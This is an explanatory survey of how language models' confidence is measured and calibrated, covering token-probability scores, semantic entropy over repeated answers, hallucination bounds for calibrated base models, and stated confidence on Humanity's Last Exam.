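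Flores and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, BART Base and Flan-T5 Base, on three translation, two question-answering and four summarisation datasets. They measured the rank correlation between each confidence score and the quality of the top output, judged by word overlap with a reference. One of the new scores correlated better with quality than all seven older ones on six of the nine datasets with BART, and on four with Flan-T5. On translation between Russian and English, BART's tail thinness had a correlation of 0.78 with quality, compared with 0.53 for mean token probability. On CNN/DailyMail news summaries, its correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.30 for the best older score.

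The gains in translation are large, but what they show is limited. The correlations are absolute values, so a score that ran in the wrong direction would still look useful. Word overlap is also a poor measure of quality for long outputs. Flores and colleagues found a summary that repeated the same phrase and still got a good rating. Despite the paper's title, a rank correlation only tests how well a score ranks outputs, so none of these scores is yet a probability of being correct.

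No formula that uses only the shape of the probability distribution can distinguish several correct answers from several wrong ones. A model might give 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 a probability of 0.2 each when asked for a prime number below 12, and give five wrong years 0.2 each when asked for an obscure birth year. The ratio and the tail thinness would be the same in both cases. In the experiments, some translations into Filipino also received high confidence despite getting key words wrong, for example translating "lakes" as "land".

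### When the answer is one token

Most of these difficulties disappear on a multiple-choice test, where a single letter is the whole answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known result of this kind. OpenAI grouped the answer options of a subset of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, by the probability the model gave to their letters. For the base model, probability and accuracy matched closely. After post-training they no longer did, although average scores on multiple-choice exams stayed about the same.

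Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks turns in a conversation.

| Average over six models | Expected calibration error |
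|---|---|
| Base | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 0.22 |

Post-training itself caused most of the loss of calibration, and the effect varied a lot between models. The calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, even though Gemma's accuracy improved from 49 to 58 percent.

The two stages of training reward different things, which probably explains much of this. A base model is trained to minimise the average of $-\log \hat{p}$ over the tokens that actually come next. If A is right on 60 percent of a group of similar questions and B on 40 percent, this loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers favours always picking A. A model that does so is right 60 percent of the time, while one that samples A with probability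 0.6 and B with 0.4 is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52$ percent of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A's chance of being right is still 0.6.

Even when the answer is a single letter, the same probability can correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Among answers with a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55 percent.

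Chat models often begin their answer to a multiple-choice question with a word like "Sure" instead of a letter, which makes the first token's probabilities harder to use. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that writing the opening of the response for the model, so that the letter comes next, lowered the calibration error and the Brier score on four benchmarks.

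### A calibrated generator and its errors

When the output is a statement instead of a letter, "calibrated" can mean two things. In the sense used so far, a stated probability matches how often outputs are correct. In the second sense, the generator itself is calibrated if it produces a statement as often as that statement occurs in real text.

Kalai and Vempala use the second sense. They call a model calibrated if, for each probability $z$, the pieces of information it generates with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in the text from which the training data came. They compare pieces of information because calibrated token probabilities guarantee little. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated token by token but write mostly gibberish.

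A generator can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong nearly every time. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it is calibrated when it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Any date it writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

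In this example, a system could print the right confidence, "1/365", next to each date. It would then be calibrated in the first sense too, and a reader would know to ignore the date. A high error rate therefore does not rule out a calibrated probability of being correct. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that researchers can often detect invented statements from a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions, and that this is consistent with their theorem.

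### Why a calibrated base model must invent facts

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch. It rests on an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fraction $\widehat{MF}$ of the items in a large sample appear exactly once, the next item drawn has a probability of about $\widehat{MF}$ of being new.

If a million training documents each state one such fact, and 200,000 of the facts appear only once, then about 20 percent of future documents will state facts that are missing from the training data. A model that only repeated facts it had seen would give them a total probability of 1, although they make up about 80 percent of future text, so it would be miscalibrated by about 0.20. A calibrated model has to put about 20 percent of its probability on unseen statements. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from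 the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

In the simplest form of the result, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms in the example come to less than 0.01. A perfectly calibrated model would then state a falsehood at least 19 percent of the time. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose rate is no higher than $\widehat{MF}$, so a much stronger general bound is impossible.

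The assumptions are partly generous to the model. The training data contain no errors, the world does not change, and no misleading prompt steers the model towards an error. Other assumptions do the real work:

- **Sparsity:** false statements of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones.
- **Regularity:** given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. (Weaker versions of the theorem relax this.)

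The regularity assumption is the most open to question. It fails for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, and in part for people with predictable habits. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for errors about systematic facts. They also find none for invented book and article titles, since most real titles appear many times in a large body of text. These errors must have other causes, perhaps a network too small to store everything.

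### Generating and classifying

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to all kinds of errors by linking generation to a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The test set for this task is half valid texts, drawn from the training distribution $p$, and half errors, drawn uniformly from $E$. Any language model can serve as the classifier by labeling a text valid if the model's probability of generating it exceeds $1/|E|$.

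Let $A$ be the set of texts above this threshold. Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of valid texts that fall below the threshold plus the share of errors that lie above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so their share can't exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of valid texts below the threshold is within $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$ of the probability that the model generates something below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, and errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives

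$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate.

If true and false statements are hard to tell apart, a model with a small $\delta$ must generate errors, whatever its architecture. The gap $\delta$ is a weak form of miscalibration, measured at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that it equals the absolute rate at which the training loss changes with a rescaling of all the probabilities above the threshold, measured at the point of no rescaling. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so ordinary base training should make $\delta$ small.

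The same approach recovers the earlier result for arbitrary facts and extends it to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. The exact bound comes near that figure only with a lot of data. It is about 8 percent with a million training examples and about 18 percent with a hundred million, in both cases minus $\delta$.

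The link to classification also covers errors that come from a weak model rather than from rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Giving up calibration, or declining to answer

Since both bounds subtract miscalibration, a badly calibrated model might seem to escape them. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that miscalibration alone is not enough. They call the total probability that a model puts on statements outside its training data its innovation rate, $g(U)$. Under sparsity and regularity, with probability at least $1 - \delta'$,

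$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta'\,|U|}\right),$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of facts and $|U|$ the number of unseen statements. When $|U|$ is vastly larger than $K$, almost everything new that the model states is false, calibrated or not.

The proof is sound, but it counts a statement as false if it cannot occur in the source of the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked judges whether new sentences could be reviews. The share of sentences that failed closely followed the share that were new, but this is weak evidence about current language models. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce false statements without stopping a model from producing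 new ones that are true.

The other way to avoid hallucination is to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything they can't answer. It never hallucinates, so by their theorem it must be miscalibrated as a model of text. They therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, contrary to the common claim that it is always inevitable.

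They blame the persistence of confident errors after post-training largely on the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with even a 1 percent chance of being right then has a higher expected score than an honest refusal. Their proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error. An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of

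$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $q > t$. With a target of 0.9, an error costs 9 points, so answering at $q = 0.8$ loses a point on average and answering at $q = 0.95$ gains half a point.

Developers can also directly train models to abstain, by adding explicit refusals to the training data or changing the reward. *I-CALM* (2026) notes, however, that much of this research deals with questions that have no answer or lack necessary details. Declining those is a different skill from declining an answerable question that the model is likely to get wrong.

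Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every target $t$, it answers when its chance of being right exceeds $t$ and declines otherwise. An evaluator can test this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without seeing token probabilities or listing every way to phrase a correct answer.

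## Agreement among repeated answers

A token probability measures how likely a model is to produce one particular text, but the same content can be worded in many ways. One can instead ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. This requires only the answers, so it also works when a model's developers don't reveal token probabilities.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed an early version, self-consistency, in 2022 for problems that take several steps of reasoning. The model works through the problem many times, and the system returns the most common final answer. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the share of samples that give this answer can serve as a confidence score. Sentences are harder to compare than final numbers because the system needs a way to decide which ones say the same thing.

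### From ten answers to a score

Suppose a model answers the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" ten times, each time in different words. Six answers give 1932, the correct year, three give 1933 and one gives 1930. The answers form three meaning classes, or sets of answers with the same meaning. The largest class holds six of the ten samples, so the semantic confidence is 0.6.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over the classes:

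$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ if each gave a different year. An entropy computed from the exact wordings would also be 2.30, because all ten strings differ.

Entropy can rank questions by how much their answers vary, but it isn't a probability of being correct. It can exceed 1, and it is a single value for the whole question, so "1932" and "1930" both get 0.90. It can also rank questions differently from semantic confidence. Ten samples split five to five have an entropy of 0.69, which suggests less uncertainty than 0.90, but their leading answer has a share of only 0.5 instead of 0.6.

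### Sorting answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy and a test for whether two answers mean the same thing. Two answers belong to the same class if each can be inferred from the other. The test includes the question, because "The capital of France is Paris" can be inferred from the single word "Paris" only when the question asks for France's capital. A small language model trained to recognise this kind of inference, called entailment, checks both directions. When Kuhn and colleagues checked the model's decisions on 300 generated answers by hand, it was right in 92.7 percent of cases on one dataset and 95.5 percent on another.

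Where token probabilities are available, the probability of a class $c$ is the sum over all the strings $s$ in it, and the semantic entropy for question $x$ is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} \hat{p}(c \mid x) \log \hat{p}(c \mid x), \qquad \hat{p}(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} \hat{p}(s \mid x).$$

The discrete version replaces $\hat{p}(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples in the class, as in the bridge example. Kuhn and colleagues estimated the sum in a third way, by averaging $-\log \hat{p}(c \mid x)$ over the classes found. This gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, although they call the estimate unbiased. For the bridge question, the estimate would be 1.34 instead of 0.90.

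The score still ranked answers well. With the largest model tested, at 30 billion parameters, the score's AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a given passage. Counting the classes gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed 1.9 classes on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The correctness labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, which can favour the wrong scores.

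In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues repeated the comparison on five datasets and six models, with ten full-sentence answers per question. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. They designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

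Neither paper tested calibration. Kuhn and colleagues explained that a Brier score would require the total probability of all possible phrasings of the correct answer, which they considered intractable. But the share of samples in a meaning class estimates this total without requiring a list of phrasings.

### Calibration over meaning classes

Nakkiran and colleagues use this idea to define calibration for free-form answers. They start with a *collapsing function* $B$, which assigns every possible answer to one of a finite number of classes. It might extract the final number from a solution to a maths problem, or use another language model to reduce sentences to short answers and merge equivalent ones. Applying $B$ to the language model's answers gives an ordinary classifier whose labels are the meanings of those answers.

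Let $\pi_x(k)$ be the probability that the model's answer to question $x$ falls in class $k$, and let $k^*$ be the most likely class. The semantic confidence is $\pi_x(k^*)$. The model is calibrated for $B$ on a set of questions if

$$\Pr\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = p\bigr) = p$$

for every confidence $p$ that occurs, where $y$ is the reference answer. Among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7, the most common answer should thus be right 70 percent of the time. The definition covers only this top answer. In the bridge example, it doesn't guarantee that an answer with a share of 0.3 is right 30 percent of the time.

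Calibration also holds only for a particular set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated on several datasets at once if it can easily recognise which dataset a question comes from. It may still be miscalibrated on a group of questions that it can't distinguish from others.

### Why training on words might calibrate meanings

Developers train base models to predict tokens, without reference to meaning classes. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that these models can still be calibrated over meaning classes because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions of text by a simple adjustment.

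Take a group of questions on which the model has a semantic confidence $\pi$ and its top answer is right with frequency $a$. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by $e^t$, then rescales all probabilities so that they sum to one. The average training loss changes by

$$\Delta(t) = \log(1 - \pi + \pi e^t) - a t.$$

The slope of this curve at $t = 0$ is $\pi - a$. Because the curve is convex, leaving the model unchanged is best exactly when $\pi = a$, which is the condition for calibration. If the confidence is 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.6, lowering the confidence to 0.6 reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question.

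Nakkiran and colleagues call a model *locally loss-optimal* if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. Their argument has three steps, and only the first has a complete proof.

1. **Calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality.** They prove this for any collapsing function, and also prove an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated.
2. **Base training leaves no easy improvement unused.** This is an assumption, which they take from Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A related theorem supports a weaker claim, about adjustments that a slightly smaller network could represent.
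3. **The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer.** To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token on, so it needs an estimate of where the sentence will end up. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small fixed computation can make the adjustment, given the model's confidence at the start and after each token. They don't prove that training would find that computation.

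The second step seems the most doubtful. A gain of 0.023 nats is small and occurs only on questions with a particular confidence, so training has to pick up quite faint signals. Błasiok and colleagues make the assumption plausible for well-trained networks in general, but experiments would have to test whether it holds for a given language model.

The argument also explains why image classifiers are often less well calibrated than base language models. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training after the loss has begun to rise.

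### What the experiments found

The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, but that training with a different objective or reasoning in writing may break the calibration. Written reasoning may break it because a model that has to work out an answer usually can't predict that answer in advance.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of maths problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt included five worked examples. Some prompts asked for a word or phrase, others asked for a full sentence, and some of the maths prompts asked for written reasoning. For every question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1.

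Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases. It made little difference whether they answered in a word or a sentence, and models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. More accurate models were no better calibrated, so a weak model can be wrong most of the time and still be well calibrated.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a second version, trained further on example responses, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on preferences between pairs of responses, was much worse. Base training and training on example responses both rewarded the model for predicting text, as the theory requires, but preference training did not. In their 2026 ICLR abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues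 blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. This comparison doesn't support so broad a claim, because the second version kept most of its calibration.

**Written reasoning** made even base models miscalibrated on the maths problems, where they became underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on GSM8K, which has easier problems, and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

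The underconfidence arises because the top answer is chosen by vote. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a maths problem in 40 percent of its attempts, and the other 60 percent are spread evenly over twelve different mistakes. The right answer wins the vote with 40 percent against 5 percent for each mistake, but its semantic confidence is only 0.4. If most problems are like this, the top answer is almost always right, so 0.4 is too low for an answer chosen by vote, although it is correct for an answer taken from a single attempt.

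A further experiment tested the proposed mechanism by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. The add-on predicted, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The model was better calibrated when this prediction was more accurate. The result fits the theory, but it comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset. Most of the combinations with poor predictions used written reasoning, which may harm calibration for other reasons.

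For the two sets of factual questions, the same language model grouped the answers and compared them with the reference. Its mistakes could therefore affect both the confidence and the correctness label. The maths results largely avoid this problem because most required only a comparison of final answers.

The evidence is strong for base models on short questions, but most people use post-trained models, which often reason before answering. For those models, agreement, like any other confidence score, has to be compared with observed errors before it is treated as a probability. Developers can also train a model so that agreement follows accuracy more closely.

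### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten samples had given 1933 as the opening year of the bridge, the semantic confidence would be 1 and the entropy 0, but the answer would be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't help with such errors, which a model may learn from common misconceptions in its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions, because the correct answers differ from what people usually write.

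In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 random samples all agreed with it. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Agreement scores may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

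Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when all the incorrect answers were inconsistent errors, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were all self-consistent errors. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because if every incorrect answer has an entropy of zero, a correct answer can at best tie with it.

The number of self-consistent errors depends on temperature, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2 at a temperature of 1. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is then 3.5 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.94, and the chance of 15 identical errors rises to about 40 percent. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 gave the best ranking, but that setting would make a model that is calibrated at 1 look overconfident.

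Confidence in unanimous answers can be calibrated even if some of them are wrong. If 97 percent are right, the calibrated confidence is 0.97. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong on some datasets. Fitting the confidence to observed errors could lower it from 1 to about 0.5 on those datasets, but it couldn't show which of the unanimous answers to trust.

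On several datasets, how often a base model's repeated answers agree matches how often they are correct. *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, concludes that most current uncertainty methods measure only whether a model's answers agree with each other, and that using them as a safeguard is a category error. This is a fair warning about individual answers, but the evidence from base models makes it too broad as a general claim.

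Asking a second model can expose some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activations as it processes an answer. Adding a classifier based on Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879.

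### Questions with several right answers

Agreement can also be low when every answer is correct. Suppose a question has five right answers and a model gives each 20 percent of the time. If the correctness rule accepts any right answer, every sample is correct, and a semantic confidence of 0.2 is far too low. If the reference contains only one of the five, chosen at random, 0.2 is calibrated, but only as a probability of matching the reference.

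*Why Don't You Know?* tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another could be answered with any item from a list, and the third lacked information needed to answer it. A response to the third kind counted as correct only if it asked for clarification, which the five models almost never did. The table shows how well four scores identified answers to reject, on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means ranking them perfectly.

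| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Number of meaning classes | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All four scores got worse because good responses looked uncertain when a question had several right answers, and bad responses looked certain when a question was unclear. *MAQA* (2024) also found that AUROC fell more on questions with several answers than on ambiguous ones, which models usually treat as having a single answer.

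*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why agreement is a better sign of correctness when there is a single right answer. If the samples are widely spread, the model can't be giving any answer a high probability, even the right one. If they are concentrated, the model may still be wrong, but a model with a low average loss can't often be both confident and wrong. Neither argument holds when there are several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that any distribution of answers would match one possible truth perfectly and miss another badly, so the distribution alone can't show how wrong the model is.

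For each question, they estimated a "true" distribution of answers from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. They then tested whether a score was higher when the model's distribution was further from the true one. On a measure that works like AUROC, semantic entropy reached 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, but only 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on two datasets where questions have several.

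These results are only weak evidence against estimating a probability of being correct. One question asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, and the true distribution is 67 percent Elsa and 33 percent Anna. A model that said "Elsa" 99 percent of the time and "Anna" otherwise would never be wrong, but Tomov and colleagues' measure would give it a substantial error because its answers don't match that distribution. *Why Don't You Know?* labels answers as right or wrong, so its smaller losses are more relevant to estimating whether an answer is correct.

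A system could try to detect ambiguous questions and discount the uncertainty score on them. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a small network to do this. Their example is the question of how many levels Pac-Man has. The reference answers are 256, the total, and 21, the number of levels before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8 percent chance of being wrong, and adding the ambiguity signal lowered this to almost zero.

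On TriviaQA, the signal raised the same rejection measure for semantic entropy from 0.641 to 0.759 with one model, Qwen3 14B. But when Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the dataset's ambiguity labels instead of the network's predictions, the score rose only to 0.673. They suggest that a graded prediction carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The network may also have learned signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. The network was not very good at detecting ambiguity, with an AUROC of about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.73 on AmbigQA, a dataset with human labels for ambiguity.

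### When the grouping goes wrong

Grouping the same samples into different classes can change the result. Suppose two of the six correct answers about the bridge give the full date, 19 March 1932. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the two-way test puts them in separate classes. The semantic confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with either "1998" or "1 October 1998".

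*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", which are compatible but not equivalent. Merging all compatible answers would cause the opposite error by grouping answers that contradict each other. For example, 1932 and 1933 are both compatible with "in the early 20th century" if "early" is read loosely. The right grouping depends on how precise an answer has to be, so it should follow the correctness rule. If the year is enough, the grouping model should ignore the day and month.

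Longer answers make the problem worse because they contain more details that can differ. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) measured a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of answers and the number of classes, for Llama 3.1 8B on a question-answering dataset. Once every answer has its own class, the discrete semantic entropy is the same for every question, so it can't rank them.

### The cost of sampling

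Generating fifty answers takes about fifty times as much computation as generating one. Grouping them by comparing every pair would take 1,225 comparisons, but Kuhn and colleagues reduce this by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. They found that fewer than 20 answers are often enough for ranking.

For some tasks, generating several answers may not be worth the extra computation. In *Why Don't You Know?*, semantic entropy was barely better than sequence probability, which requires only one answer. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had a much larger advantage over entropy computed from wordings, but their models answered in full sentences, which vary more in wording, so grouping answers by meaning removed more of that variation.

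Calibration requires more samples than ranking. If the true share is 0.6, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.07 with fifty. The estimate is also biased upward, because the system picks whichever class happens to be largest. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, the larger class will hold 62 percent of ten samples on average, and 56 percent of fifty. The same model would look more confident with fewer samples, so a correction fitted with fifty samples per question would not be valid for a system that takes ten.

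## The model's own estimate of whether it is right

Comparing repeated answers takes many samples and can't reveal an error that all the answers share. Another approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, or to read an estimate from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text.

### Three ways to get an estimate

The simplest way to get a model's estimate is to ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 percent along with the answer. This works with any chat service because the confidence is part of the text reply. But the model generates the number like any other text, and learning how people use the phrase "90 percent" doesn't specifically train it to use the phrase for answers that are right 90 percent of the time.

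In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models whether a proposed answer was true. Their prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability that the model assigns to option A. This requires access to token probabilities. If a service hides them, a user can ask repeatedly and count the replies, as *The Value Axis* (2026) did with 100 yes-or-no replies per question from the model Qwen3-8B.

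A small classifier can also estimate correctness from the activations. Its input is a vector $h$, for instance the activations of the last layer at the last token, and its output is

$$\hat{q} = \sigma(v \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights $v$ and $b$ on answers that they have already labelled, so they need labels as well as access to the network's internals. Outsiders therefore can't build such a classifier for most commercial models.

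The labels determine what the classifier predicts. *The Value Axis* found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that predicted whether the model mostly called its answer to a competition maths question correct, with an AUROC above 0.75. The direction predicts the model's own assessment of its answer, and that assessment can be wrong.

All three methods can be used before or after the model answers, but the correct estimate depends on when they are used. Suppose a model gives the correct year for a bridge's opening in six of ten attempts. Before it answers, the correct estimate is 0.6. Once it has written a year, an ideal estimate would be close to 1 if the year is right and close to 0 if it is wrong.

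### Early results and a newer comparison

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, code and predicting the last word of a passage. The "True" probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the probabilities produced without them already contained much of the information needed to rank answers. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers than for short ones.

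"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes models trained to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The training target was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a Brier score of 0.15 on new trivia questions. On last-word prediction, its AUROC was 0.61 and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering "50 percent". Training on four tasks, including last-word prediction, improved those scores to 0.85 and 0.11. On maths word problems, which were in neither training set, training on the four tasks raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

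*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of estimate on three open-weight chat models, with 7, 8 and 9 billion parameters, and three sets of factual questions. The expected calibration error on first answers was 0.15 to 0.48 for stated percentages, 0.15 to 0.44 for the "True" probability, and 0.04 to 0.08 for a classifier on activations.

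The classifier had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues had fitted it to observed accuracy but had not adjusted the other two scores. They trained it to predict the accuracy of a whole group of answers with similar token probabilities, which did little to make it separate right from wrong answers within a group. For Gemma 2 9B on science questions, the stated percentage had a better Brier score than the classifier over whole conversations (0.107 against 0.122), although its calibration error was about four times as large.

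A user's disagreement can also make a model's stated confidence less well calibrated. When a follow-up message urged Llama 3.1 8B to change its answer to a trivia question, the calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.42. The calibration error of the classifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained on such conversations stayed below 0.06.

### Stated confidence in current commercial models

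Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* provides calibration figures for many commercial models. It is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, built with the Center for AI Safety. Each model states an answer and a confidence, and another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference. The calibration error is a root mean square,

$$\sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2},$$

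which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. The table shows some of Scale AI's results for 1 May 2026, as listed in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column, which is simply 100 minus the accuracy, is the error a model would have if it always stated 100 percent.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error at a constant 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46 | 51 | 54 |
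| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 41 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 67 | 76 |

Gemini's confidence was hardly better calibrated than a constant 100 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro did best, but its improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5 Pro, may come entirely from answering more questions correctly. In February 2026, an earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reported that GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 32 percent and a calibration error of 49. Each model's calibration error is 18 or 19 points lower than it would be if the model always stated 100 percent confidence.

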